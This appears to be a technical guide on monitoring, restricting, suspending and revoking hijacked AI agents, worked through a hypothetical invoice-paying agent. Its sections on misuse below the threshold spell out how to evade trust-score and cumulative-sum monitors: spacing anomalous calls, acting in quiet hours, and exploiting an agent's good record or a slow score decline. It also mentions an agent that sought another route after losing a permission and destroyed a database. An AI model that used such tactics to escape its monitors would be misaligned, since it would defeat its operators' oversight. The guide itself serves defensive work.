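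Recovery is much slower. Each normal outcome multiplies the score's distance from 1 by 0.99, so raising the score from 0.274 back to 0.8 takes 129 normal outcomes, or about 65 seconds at the invoice agent's rate. A sandboxed agent can't produce normal outcomes, because the gate denies its requests. Someone would have to release it before its score could recover, and the paper doesn't describe how.

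The score's long-run average depends on how often anomalies occur. If a fraction *a* of outcomes are anomalies, the average settles where the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − *a*)*r*(1 − *t*) = *adt*

*t* = (1 − *a*)*r* / ((1 − *a*)*r* + *ad*)

The score's long-run average is about 0.77 when 1% of outcomes are anomalies and about 0.39 when 5% are. The formula treats false labels like real anomalies, so frequent false labels can remove a healthy agent's write access. Suppose the company's software wrongly labels every twentieth outcome an anomaly. The agent loses write access by the third false label, after 60 outcomes. Its score falls below 0.3 at the seventh, after 140 outcomes or 70 seconds. The sandbox would stop this agent before its score settled at the long-run average.

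Payments are even more exposed because the banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so an agent that starts at 0.8 loses this permission after one anomaly. If it then tries to pay an invoice, the gate denies the call, and AgentCap counts every denial as another anomaly. A single false label followed by two ordinary payment attempts can therefore sandbox the agent, within seconds if it keeps trying. The invoice company should exclude denials for low trust from the score, or tell the agent to stop attempting payments until its score recovers.

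Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao varied one setting at a time across 23 configurations. The table shows how many anomalies it took to sandbox the agent.

| Setting | Values tried | Anomalies before sandboxing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after an anomaly, *d* | 0.1 to 0.7, in steps of 0.1 | 10 at 0.1; 5 at 0.2; 3 at 0.3; 2 from 0.4 to 0.6; 1 at 0.7 |
| Recovery rate, *r* | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 3 each time |
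| First limit, which removes sensitive permissions | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 3 each time |
| Second limit, which sandboxes the agent | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Starting score | 0.6 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1 | 2 at 0.6; 3 at 0.7 and 0.8; 4 at 0.9 and 1.0 |

The gate never blocked a legitimate request in these trials, but each trial contained only one such request, and none tested false labels. The recovery rate *r* appears not to matter because a short run of anomalies leaves almost no time for recovery, but it matters a great deal for a healthy agent that occasionally receives false labels. At a 5% anomaly rate, raising *r* from 0.005 to 0.05 lifts the long-run average from 0.24 to 0.76.

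AgentCap's main results are good but provide little evidence about the score. On AgentDojo, a public set of tests for attacks on agents, AgentCap cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. The gate's other checks, such as the rule that a payment's recipient must come from a trusted source, could have done this without the score. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell by 7.2 percentage points. The gate evidently denies some legitimate calls, and each denial lowers the score.

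### Misuse that stays below the threshold

An attacker who knows or guesses the threshold can space out anomalous calls enough to avoid triggering it. Under AgentCap's default settings, an agent that makes one anomalous call in every 100 keeps its write access indefinitely, because its trust score never falls below about 0.595. At two calls a second, that allows 1,728 anomalous calls a day. If a hijacked agent's calls all looked normal, its trust score would steadily rise.

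Cumulative sums can miss small attacks in a similar way. In the earlier example, the invoice agent normally paid two new suppliers an hour and the monitor allowed three. An attacker who adds one fraudulent supplier an hour raises the average to three. Some hours would exceed three by chance and might eventually trigger an alarm, but an attacker who can see the agent's schedule could add suppliers only during quiet hours.

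Counting payments over a longer window makes the fraud easier to detect. If payments to new suppliers arrive independently, one extra payment in an hour is only 0.7 standard deviations above average. Over 24 hours, one extra payment every hour brings the total to 72 instead of 48, which is about 3.5 standard deviations above average and unlikely to be chance. But the company would learn of the fraud a day late, and a patient attacker could add one payment every six hours instead. A daily limit on the total value of payments to new suppliers would cap the loss even if the fraud went undetected.

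An agent's good record can also protect an attacker who hijacks it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system that several agents share, starts each agent with a trust score of 1 and blocks it from writing or deleting when the score falls below 0.3. Each new signal counts for less as the agent's history grows. A new agent would lose write access after about 27 pieces of flagged content in a row, while an agent with a full score and 1,000 earlier signals would lose it after about 290. This keeps a short run of bad signals from ruining an established agent's score, but it also gives a hijacker more than ten times as many attempts as they would get with a new agent.

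Rules that react only to sudden changes miss slow ones. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) tested a policy called TRAP, which combines trust, stability and risk into one score and assigns the agent one of six levels of authority. TRAP lowers the level only if the score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval. The researchers compared it with a symmetric policy, which lowers the level after three consecutive readings below a limit.

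The simulation ran 100 sequences, each with a 20-interval period of degradation. The table shows the average number of those intervals in which the agent had more authority than its current score justified.

| How the score declined | TRAP | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

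TRAP was far better against a sudden drop and far worse against a gradual one of the same size. Shihab and colleagues suggest using both rules, so that the agent is restricted immediately after a sharp drop and also whenever its score stays below a fixed level, but they didn't test this. They used synthetic scores rather than a real agent and didn't calibrate their thresholds on real data, so an operator can use the design but needs to calibrate its own thresholds.

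### Tuning the trigger on real sessions

The invoice company should set its thresholds using data from its own sessions. Researchers often test a threshold on the same data they used to set it, as the study of kernel-level evidence reports for its own figures. The procedure below assumes an invented volume of 1,000 sessions a day.

1. **Replay past logs.** The company runs the trigger over old sessions and counts how many it would have ended. Once the trigger fires, later alarms in that session don't count, because the session would already be over. Past logs probably contain few attacks, so an engineer should add simulated ones, including slow ones. A replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to a denial, which matters for a score like AgentCap's.

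2. **Set a false-alarm budget.** The company picks the threshold that keeps false alarms on harmless sessions within an agreed limit, then checks it on sessions that played no part in the choice. If a hard rule never fires in 30,000 harmless sessions, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Small differences are much harder to establish. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 0.95% takes about 150,000 harmless sessions. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proves limits on both kinds of error for a monitor that uses the same runs for training and calibration, which could help a company with few logs.

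3. **Run it in alert-only mode.** The trigger watches live sessions and records what it would have done, while existing rules keep protecting the system. In its gateway for agents, AWS lets operators mark a policy LOG_ONLY. The gateway evaluates it on every request and reports the outcome, but enforces only the policies marked ACTIVE. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises testing this way first to avoid unintended denials.

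4. **Count the would-be revocations.** With the invented detector, 30 days would bring about 300 false alarms and three compromised sessions. The company should check each alarm, enter the results in the cost rule, and compare revocation with a cheaper action. The trial should include a month end. It should also sample sessions that raised no alarm, since otherwise nobody learns what the trigger missed.

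5. **Set a separate threshold for restoring access.** Suppose that AgentCap removed write access below 0.4 and restored it at the same value. An agent at 0.392 would regain access after two normal outcomes, or one second. If restoration required 0.7, it would take 71 outcomes, or about 36 seconds. A hijacked agent could still earn these by reading harmless invoices, so reads shouldn't count towards the right to make payments.

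6. **Retest after every change.** A new model may make calls in a different order, and a new task changes what normal work looks like. The company should repeat the replay and return the trigger to alert-only mode until the false-alarm rate settles, while hard rules stay active.

The threshold for restoring an agent's level can be adjusted without weakening the trigger. In Shihab and colleagues' simulation, requiring four good readings instead of two before raising the level lengthened the average recovery from 9.5 to 11.7 intervals, but TRAP still restricted the agent in the same interval as the sudden drop. Changing the size of the drop that triggered a restriction from 0.05 to 0.15 did not affect recovery time.

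Retests need attacks that nobody used for tuning, or the company may only be measuring how well it fixed known cases. Anthropic strengthened its auto mode classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared a set of successful attacks. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. A retest should compare the two versions attack by attack, because a higher overall catch rate can hide attacks that only the new version misses.

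## Choosing between restricting, suspending and revoking

When a trigger fires, the invoice company can do anything from slowing its agent down to revoking every credential the agent holds. Under the cost rule, the best choice is the cheapest response that still prevents the loss, so the company has to know what each response stops and how much ordinary work stops with it.

### Six responses and what they cost

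| Response | Harm it prevents | Work it interrupts | How the operator undoes it | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | bulk harm, such as copying thousands of invoices | none, but everything takes longer | resets the limit | an unusual rate, with nothing else wrong |
| Remove one permission | misuse of that permission | tasks that need it | grants it again | several odd actions of one kind |
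| Require approval | harmful actions that the approver recognises | each covered action waits for a person | turns approval off | one important action that doesn't fit the task |
| Suspend the identity | all new calls under the agent's name | all calls to tools | lifts the block; the credentials stay the same | several signs together, or one sign shortly before a large loss |
| Revoke the credentials | use of the credentials by anyone, including a thief | all calls to tools until the agent has new credentials | can't; issues new ones | proof or strong suspicion that somebody else can use the key |
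| Stop the process | harm the agent can do without credentials, such as running commands on its own machine | everything, including half-finished tasks | restarts the agent | the agent is running commands or code that nobody approved |

Slowing the agent requires the least evidence because doing it by mistake does little harm. If the gateway cut the invoice agent from two calls a second to one every ten seconds, the agent could make 54 calls instead of 1,080 in the nine minutes the engineer takes to decide. That would help against bulk copying but do almost nothing against one large fraudulent payment.

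Requiring a clerk to approve each call slows the agent down. If the clerk needs 30 seconds per call, an agent that normally makes 60 calls in that time makes one, so the company can require approval for only a few kinds of action, such as payments to a bank account that has recently changed.

An agent that loses one permission keeps running and may look for another way to finish its task, as the PocketOS agent did. Before relying on a partial restriction, the operator should check that no other credential the agent can access grants the same permission.

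Stopping the process comes last in the table because it interrupts the most work. A serious compromise usually calls for revoking the key as well, in case an attacker has copied it.

### Questioning the user before cutting off the agent

Valente and Zalewski distinguish between challenges and containments. A challenge requires more information before the system decides on a request. The user may have to explain why they need a file, touch a security key, get a manager's approval or take a selfie to prove they are at the machine. A containment lasts longer and takes away some or all of the user's access. The user can lift some containments by passing a challenge, but only the security team can lift others, and it may interview the user and their manager first.

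An agent can't touch a security key, so the challenge goes to the person who prompted it. In the paper's sales-report example, that person must first confirm that they meant the agent to open the confidential strategy document, then get approval from the team that owns it. The approval matters because this user's own recent behaviour looks suspicious, and a dishonest user would readily confirm the request. The system contains the user once they have failed the challenges and a slower analysis has examined more of the recent activity.

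The invoice agent works from standing instructions, often at night, so a challenge sent at 03:00 might get no answer until morning. The company has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. A sensible default is to let the agent keep reading invoices but hold the questioned payment until someone responds. The answer must also come through a channel that the agent can't reach, because an agent with access to the clerk's mailbox could approve its own request.

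This design paper reports no outcome data, such as how often challenges interrupt honest users or how many containments are mistakes.

### Four levels of response on a computing cluster

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for research clusters where many users share machines. Each agent has a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes that its task requires. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does, and by default a central verifier compares the record with the profile once a second. AEGIS's response depends on how serious the violation is.

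| Violation | Response | What the response leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | limits the agent's processor time and memory | all its access |
| Moderate | removes its access to shared files | its credentials and the running job |
| Severe | pauses the job | credentials that a thief may have copied |
| Critical | ends the job and revokes its credentials | effects already under way elsewhere |

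AEGIS detected all four test attacks in each of three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. That figure largely reflects the test design, because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. The delay was 5 seconds with ten-second intervals and 50 milliseconds with 100-millisecond intervals. These times don't include how long the scheduler then takes to pause or end a job, which the paper doesn't measure.

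The attacks sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes before detection, and even 50 bytes can hold a 32-byte secret key. Throttling the agent after detection would limit the theft of a large dataset, but it would not help if the agent had already sent out a password.

AEGIS raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. With a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% of actions, which would be far too high for a system that ends jobs automatically. Cluster operators could reasonably start with the two milder responses and measure their own false-alarm rate before turning on the others.

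Agents on these clusters run with the researcher's own login credentials, so revoking those credentials would probably lock out the researcher too. The invoice company issues its agent's certificate in the agent's own name, so revoking that certificate doesn't lock out a person.

### Withdrawing one kind of action from every agent

Sometimes the problem lies outside any single agent. If the same malicious invoice has reached five agents, suspending one leaves the other four running. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the operator can withdraw a type of action instead of suspending an agent.

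In this design, agents hold no credentials for production systems. An agent proposes an action, and an admission service checks the proposal and signs a permit for that one action. A separate program, the broker, checks the permit again and carries out the action with its own credentials. The design has seven mechanisms for withdrawing authority.

| Mechanism | Effect | Possible use at the invoice company |
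|---|---|---|
| Level downgrade | limits what agents may do alone and sends the rest to a person | payments above $1,000 need a clerk |
| Domain suspension | refuses every new proposal of one kind | no agent may change bank details |
| Certificate invalidation | makes the broker refuse unused permits | approved payments that the broker hasn't yet carried out don't go ahead |
| Validator quarantine | removes an unreliable automated checker from the vote on proposals | a model that approved a fraudulent payment loses its vote |
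| Identity rotation | replaces the broker's credentials and voids permits tied to the old ones | somebody may have copied the payment system's key |
| Human-only fallback | requires a person to approve every action | the cause is unknown and several agents behave oddly |
| Replay sweep | checks recent permits against an updated policy | the company looks for past payments that its new rule would have refused |

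A domain suspension also blocks actions that a person would have approved, because the service checks for suspensions before it decides whether to ask for approval. If clerks still need to push urgent changes through the same system, the company should choose a level downgrade.

Falling back to human-only approval gives staff much more work during an incident. In He and Yu's tests, automation handled 68.2% of the actions that a person would otherwise have had to approve, so switching it off would roughly triple the number of approvals (1/(1 − 0.682) ≈ 3.1). Suspending or downgrading one kind of action adds much less work, provided somebody knows which kind is dangerous.

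The prototype notified its brokers of a revocation within 12.4 milliseconds in 95% of cases. It ran on a single workstation and simulated the systems it controlled, so a company with brokers in several locations should expect longer delays. The ledger marks completed actions so that somebody can respond, but nothing in the design reverses them.

### Three ways to treat an exposed key

An access key on a public web page is strong evidence of risk, but cloud providers disagree about what to do with it. AWS restricts the key and leaves it working, explaining that disabling it could disrupt the customer's production systems.

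The restriction is a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3, which AWS last edited in March 2026. It denies about 100 kinds of action, including starting servers, creating users and running AI models. Thieves typically use these to run up charges or gain lasting access.

If the invoice agent used a long-term AWS key instead of temporary credentials, the quarantine would stop its normal work, because the policy denies reading files from storage buckets and the agent reads scanned invoices from one. The policy doesn't deny terminating servers, writing files to a bucket or reading passwords from AWS's store for secrets, so a thief could still do any of these if the key's own permissions allowed it. Datadog Security Labs' *Known compromised IAM user access key* warns that the previous version of the policy also left gaps, and urges customers to deal with the key as soon as possible.

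The UK Ministry of Justice's cloud hosting service, Modernisation Platform, describes a stricter approach in its guide *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response*. When AWS reports an exposed key, the platform's software takes seconds to disable the key, deny the affected user every action and alert the engineer on call. Google Cloud offers a setting that automatically disables an exposed service account key and notifies the project's owners.

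The difference makes sense if the responder can't judge how much harm a mistake would do. AWS doesn't know whether a hospital's booking system depends on the key, so it chooses a response that most customers can tolerate. The invoice company knows exactly what its agent does, so it should disable the key.

### When suspension is the wrong choice

Suspension suits an agent whose behaviour is doubtful but whose key has not been compromised, since new credentials wouldn't fix the behaviour. The company can place the certificate on hold, investigate, and lift the hold without issuing anything new, whereas the kill switch in Sharif's profile would require the company to reissue credentials.

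If somebody has copied the private key, lifting a suspension also restores the thief's access. The company has to revoke the certificate and generate a new key, though it can block the old one first because a block is quick. Kruse, in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, recommends disabling an exposed key before deleting it, in case an application turns out to need it. If the invoice agent returns to service, it should use a new key.

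Often nobody can prove that a key was copied. If the invoice agent's private key has appeared in a log file that 40 employees can read, the company should assume that it was. How much evidence the company needs before revoking depends on the cost of reissuing. If the CA issues a replacement automatically, a mistaken revocation might cost $50 instead of $500, and under the cost rule revoking would then require no more evidence than the $50 suspension.

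Stolen tokens can also start working again when a suspension ends. Google Cloud can't revoke the access tokens it issues to service accounts, so disabling an account only blocks its tokens until the account is enabled again. In its guide, Google tells customers to wait at least 60 minutes before enabling the account, or longer if they have extended the tokens' lifetime, which can reach 12 hours. The invoice agent's tokens last 15 minutes. If a clerk cleared the agent after five minutes, a token stolen just before the block would work for another ten, enough for 1,200 calls.

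The company can avoid the wait by leaving the gateway's cut-off time in place when it lifts the block. The agent then gets a new token, and the gateway keeps rejecting every token issued before the cut-off.

### Restoring an agent after a compromise

The order matters here as it does in the cut-off procedure, because a hasty restart can destroy evidence or bring the attacker back.

1. Preserve the logs before anyone restarts or deletes anything. The copy should include the gateway's and tools' records, the documents the agent read and any notes it saved for later sessions. One of those may hold the instruction that misled it.
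2. Find the cause. Google Cloud's guide tells investigators to search for every call the compromised identity made, including calls through accounts it could impersonate. They should also look for keys and user accounts created during the incident, since an account the attacker created would survive the revocation of the agent's credentials.
3. Rotate every credential the agent could read. Modernisation Platform gives its engineers a similar instruction. At the invoice company, the list has to cover files and settings on the agent's machine as well as the credentials issued to it.
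4. Repair the data. Kruse suggests restoring it from a backup made before the exposure. The invoice company would start with suppliers' bank details.
5. Issue a new identity with narrower permissions. The agent needs a new name as well as a new key, because the gateway's deny rule covers the old name and should stay in force. At first the new agent might pay only suppliers whose bank details haven't changed for 90 days.
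6. Watch the agent closely. If the fault used to affect one invoice in 50, a run of 150 clean invoices would have only about a 5% chance of occurring with the fault still present. At 1,000 invoices a day, that takes less than four hours. A fault that affected one invoice in 10,000 would need about a month.
7. Record who approved the restart, what evidence they saw and which permissions they granted. He and Yu have each approver sign the exact action together with a fingerprint of the evidence, so that nobody can reuse the approval for something else.

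In the third step, the old key can be disabled before or after the new one is deployed. For a routine replacement, Google Cloud tells customers to deploy the new key everywhere before disabling the old one, which avoids an outage. Kruse bases the order on what the key can reach. If it only reads data that the owner meant to publish, the replacement can come first. A key that can schedule payments should stop working immediately, even if that leaves the agent idle for an hour.

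After a false alarm, the company can skip rotating the agent's credentials and giving it a new identity. It should still record the cause, or the same harmless event will lead to another suspension.

### When the agent belongs to another organisation

The supplier portal may also suspend the invoice agent, and either side could be at fault. The portal's staff can't see the company's logs, and the company may see only that its agent's requests have started to fail.

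*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses economics to examine a platform's power to block agents. The platform needs this power to stop unsafe agents, but it can also use safety as a pretext to keep out agents that threaten its business. The paper proposes that emergency suspensions have a time limit and a logged technical reason. Where the risk is disputed or the fault can be fixed, the agent's provider should get notice, a chance to fix it, an appeal and a way to get the agent recertified. If the danger is immediate and severe, the platform may suspend first and review later. The paper offers these safeguards as possible rules and doesn't derive them from its economic model.

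When AWS quarantines a key, it tells the customer which key is affected, how it was exposed if AWS knows, when AWS detected the exposure, and what to do next. AWS posts the notice on a dashboard, emails it to the customer's security contact, and opens a support case where the customer can reply. The portal could copy most of this. It should send the notice to a person, because a hijacked agent that reads the company's mail could delete the message or answer it, so the company has to give the portal a security contact when it first registers the agent.

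A time limit suits a suspension for doubtful behaviour. The portal could let the suspension lapse after 24 hours unless a staff member renews it and gives a reason. A block on a copied key should never lapse.

### A doubtful case: three new bank accounts

Between 13:50 and 14:00, the invoice agent changes the bank details of three suppliers and schedules a payment to each. The calls come from its usual machine with the right certificate, and its software passes the integrity check. Each change again has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the running score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which is high enough to suspend the agent's credentials but not to revoke them.

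The company can prevent the loss without suspending the agent, because the loss would come from payments that won't leave before the 18:00 bank run. At 14:00:01 the gateway removes the agent's permissions to schedule payments and change bank details, and the payment tool holds the three orders. The agent continues to read invoices and compare them with purchase orders, which is safe only if it has no tool that could send documents outside the company.

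A clerk phones the suppliers, using numbers from old records because a fraudster could have put a false number on the invoice. By 14:20 all three have confirmed that the same group bought them and that they now use its bank. Because the changes had one cause, they should have counted once, which lowers the score to 4. The clerk releases the payments, and the gateway restores both permissions. At 1,000 invoices a day, about 14 have waited up to 20 minutes, and none has missed the bank run.

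If one supplier hadn't answered by 18:00, the company could have held that payment back for a day and released the other two. If a supplier had denied the change, the company would have run the full cut-off procedure and searched for the document that caused the change.

### A clear case: one key in two places

At 02:10 the gateway completes a full handshake with a client that presents the invoice agent's certificate. The connection comes from a foreign hosting company where the invoice company runs nothing. The agent's own connection is still open from its usual machine, and the platform's records show only one running copy. The new client produced a valid signature during the handshake, so somebody else can use the agent's private key.

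The company runs the full cut-off procedure without telephoning suppliers, because the calls would add nothing. The CA revokes the certificate with the reason keyCompromise. A suspension would block the thief just as quickly, but no later finding could make the old key safe again.

The gateway's log shows an earlier connection from the same place at 01:40, which no rule flagged. In 30 minutes, a thief working at the agent's rate could have made 3,600 calls. The agent's certificates last five minutes, so the thief must have obtained a newer one between 01:40 and 02:10. The agent's machine may still be leaking keys, and a new key on the same machine would be no safer than the old one.

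The company therefore saves a copy of the machine for investigators and builds the replacement agent on a clean machine. It replaces the refresh token, the AWS credentials and the portal login, all of which the thief could have read. The new agent, invoice-agent-08, starts at 09:00 with permission to read invoices but not to pay them. Accountants check everything done under the old agent's name since 01:40, then check earlier activity, because the theft may have happened before the first known connection. The payments scheduled overnight are still in the queue, so the company has until 18:00 to cancel the fraudulent ones.

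## Deciding what software may do alone and what needs a person

When the invoice agent changed three suppliers' bank details, software removed two of its permissions within a second, and a clerk then spent 20 minutes finding out why. The company could instead have left the agent's permissions unchanged until somebody approved the restriction, or let software revoke every credential and start a replacement agent without human review.

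### Four arrangements for the same alarm

The table applies four arrangements to the hypothetical detector that flags 1% of harmless sessions. At 1,000 sessions a day, the detector raises about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm about every ten days. The delays are also hypothetical and include only the time taken to decide.

| Arrangement | Delay, and calls made in it | False containments | Staff time | Who answers for a mistake | How an attacker could exploit it |
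|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 9 minutes; 1,080 calls | few, if the engineer investigates properly | 90 minutes a day | the engineer | bury the real alarm under false ones, or strike when nobody is on duty |
| A person approves first | 3 minutes; 360 calls | those the engineer fails to catch | 30 minutes a day | the engineer who approved | plant evidence that makes the alarm look harmless |
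| Software contains, a person reviews | 1 second; 2 calls | about ten a day, each lasting until the review | 90 minutes a day | the owner of the rule, then the reviewer | provoke a containment |
| Fully automatic | 1 second; 2 calls | about ten a day, each lasting until someone complains | almost none | the owner of the rule | provoke a containment, or learn what makes the software restore access |

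Approval takes less time than a plain alert because the software has already collected the evidence and prepared the containment, so the engineer only has to accept or reject it. But the engineer sees the evidence the software selected, and may be responsible for a decision they had little part in making.

A company can't hold software responsible for a mistake, so each automatic rule needs a named owner who chose its threshold and can turn it off.

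Fully automatic action suits events where a person would learn nothing useful by looking first. For example, GitHub automatically revokes its own valid tokens when someone publishes them in public code. No investigation could make those tokens secret again. Fully automatic action doesn't suit most of the invoice company's alarms, because the clerk's telephone call can change what the right response is.

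### How quickly an intruder moves

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that sells automated response, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to another system, a period it calls breakout time. It says intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes.

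An engineer who decides in nine minutes would beat the average intruder but not the fastest ones. Before relying on that engineer, the company needs to know how many intrusions take less than nine minutes, and the average doesn't show that. CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to stress speed, but a single vendor's records can still show that very fast intrusions happen.

Breakout time probably overstates how long a defender has to stop an AI agent. An intruder in a company network has to find a way from the first machine to something valuable, whereas a hijacked agent already holds credentials for the tools it was built to use. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, with no breakout involved.

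Another estimate comes from ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for payment. *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*, a product post about Microsoft's security software carried by D365 Hub, draws on dozens of cases and estimates that an analyst has less than 20 minutes to act once the attacker starts deploying the ransomware. This figure does not measure how long analysts take to respond.

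Automated defence can also be slow. A fixed rule can act quickly, and in Ghifiardi's cloud test a refusal came within 303 milliseconds of a decoy login. An AI model that investigates before it acts takes longer. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI defenders against AI attackers in simulated networks. In one scenario a defender running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, needed 48 minutes to contain the attacker fully, even though it had set up 17 firewall rules early on.

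### When to act before asking

The cost rule from the threshold section also settles whether software should contain the agent before a person has looked. Only the meaning of the terms changes. Let *p* again be the probability that the session is compromised. Let *C* be the cost of a mistaken containment that lasts until the review, and *D* the extra loss if containment waits for a person. Asking first costs *pD* on average, and acting first costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so software should act first when

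*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

This assumes that the person decides correctly after looking. The table uses the $50 suspension and the invented detector, whose alarms are correct 0.94% of the time.

| Situation | Extra loss from waiting, *D* | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00; fraudulent payments can't leave before 18:00, and the agent can do nothing else harmful | $0 | 100% | ask first |
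| 14:00; the agent could copy supplier records while the engineer decides | $500 | 9.1% | ask first |
| 17:55; the bank run will start before the engineer answers | $50,000 | 0.1% | act first |

The same alarm from the same detector calls for a different response four hours later, so a company with one policy for all hours will either interrupt its agent needlessly in the afternoon or lose money just before the bank run.

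Both costs rise at night. If nobody answers until morning, a hijacked agent has longer to do harm and a mistaken suspension lasts longer. The company can reduce *C* by holding only the payments at night, as it does when a challenge goes unanswered.

### How Microsoft contains attacks automatically

Microsoft's security suite, Defender, has a function called automatic attack disruption that acts before a person reviews. Microsoft describes three stages.

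1. Defender combines signals from devices, identities, email and cloud applications into one incident.
2. It identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls and is using to spread.
3. It contains them, for example by disabling an account or cutting a device off from the network.

Microsoft says it uses automatic containment only where its detectors are at least 99% precise, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 alarms are true. It bases this figure on production data, and its experts help classify the incidents. Microsoft first runs a new detector in audit mode, then releases it gradually. The invoice company's alert-only trial would be similar, except that Microsoft can test on many customers at once.

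Precision of 99% is hard to reach when attacks are rare. If 1 in 10,000 of the invoice agent's sessions is compromised and a detector catches 95% of those, it can flag only about one harmless session in a million to reach 99% precision. The invented detector flags 10,000 in a million. Microsoft gets closer to its target by acting on whole incidents rather than single signs, much as the running score in the previous sections multiplies the evidence from several weak signs.

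Microsoft measured the precision of its own product, and precision does not account for attacks that the detectors missed. The figure also covers attacks on ordinary accounts and devices. An AI agent running on its usual machine may leave few of the signals that these detectors combine when it follows a malicious instruction.

The design is more useful to the invoice company than the percentage. The customer's security team can undo every automatic action. One type of containment blocks a suspect user on protected devices but leaves the account enabled. Another isolates a device for a limited time while letting it reach the security services that investigators need. The invoice company could similarly cut the agent off from payments but keep its connection to the logging system.

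Microsoft also lets customers exclude particular users, devices and addresses from automatic containment, but recommends against it. An excluded account is an obvious target for an attacker who learns of the exclusion. If the invoice company excluded its payroll agent because a stoppage would be costly, it would remove the protection from one of the agents that most need it.

### What a reviewer adds

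A reviewer helps most when the detector is often wrong. Suppose a mistaken revocation costs $500 and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes. With a 99% precise detector, 100 proposals contain one mistake on average, so reviewing them saves an average of $400. It also delays the 99 correct revocations. If each delay costs more than about $4, requiring approval costs more than it saves.

With the invented detector, 99 of 100 proposals are mistakes. The reviewer now catches about 79 of them and saves nearly $40,000, while delaying one correct revocation. If the reviewer also wrongly rejected a fifth of the correct proposals, at $50,000 each, the average loss would be about $9,400, so the reviewer would still be worth having.

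These figures assume that the reviewer keeps reviewing each case carefully. An engineer who sees about 105 false alarms for each true one has good reason to expect the next to be false, and may start closing alarms after a glance. This decline in attention from repeated false alarms is called alert fatigue. A precise detector can lead to the opposite mistake, because an engineer who has approved 99 correct proposals may approve the hundredth without reading it.

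The company can't detect either habit from the engineer's record. An engineer who dismisses every alarm from the hypothetical detector is right 99% of the time, and so is an engineer who approves every proposal from a detector with 99% precision. A careful reviewer might score about the same.

A better check is to add made-up proposals to the queue, some plainly mistaken, and see which ones the engineer rejects. Five mistaken ones are enough to tell careful reviewing from automatic approval, because a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes would miss all five only about once in 3,000 tries. Approving a test proposal must not affect any real agent, and the engineer should know that tests happen, but not when.

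The software must also give the engineer enough information to assess a proposal, which a score of 64 and two buttons don't provide. For the three bank accounts, a useful screen would show the old and new details, the invoices the agent had read, the time of the next payment run and what each choice would stop. It should also show the innocent explanation that best fits the evidence, because the software was looking for an attack when it gathered that evidence.

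### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

An automatic block can go wrong even when every part works roughly as designed. One example is Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, which rates users by risk and lets customers automatically block those it rates as risky.

On 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been storing some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, instead of only information about the tokens. This affected a small percentage of users. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens, but in doing so it also sent customers alerts that those users' credentials might have leaked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces this explanation from Microsoft's support staff, who said they had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens. In TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*,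 a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the company had generated the alerts inadvertently.

Microsoft said the alerts came between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the audit log that Office 365 for IT Pros published shows the revocation at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April. Entra had added the application responsible, MACE Credential Revocation, to that customer's system less than two minutes before the revocation.

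No reliable count of the locked-out users has emerged, only administrators' accounts on Reddit that nobody could verify. One administrator reported about half a dozen blocked accounts, according to TechRadar. In posts that Wancore collected, one IT services firm reported losing about a third of its accounts, and a company that monitors security for others reported more than 20,000 notifications overnight. One person spending a minute on each notification would need 333 hours to read them all. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that even users who signed in without passwords lost access, which points to false alarms.

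Invalidating the tokens was a sensible precaution, and by itself would only have made users sign in again. The lockouts happened because the invalidation also triggered a false leaked-credential alert, and the rules treated that alert as reason enough to block access. Such an alert is normally one of the strongest signals, but its usual reliability didn't prevent the lockouts because the error arose at the source and affected many accounts at once.

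A person could get back in by resetting a password, as the writer at Office 365 for IT Pros did. An agent under a similar rule would probably stay blocked until an administrator cleared it.

### Noticing when the sensor has failed

The invoice company can guard against this kind of error by limiting how many containments can be in effect at once. Its hypothetical detector raises about ten false alarms a day. If these are independent, about seven in a million five-minute periods will contain three or more, or one period in roughly 17 months. Three alarms in five minutes therefore suggest a common cause, such as a faulty sensor, a new release of the agent or a real attack on several sessions.

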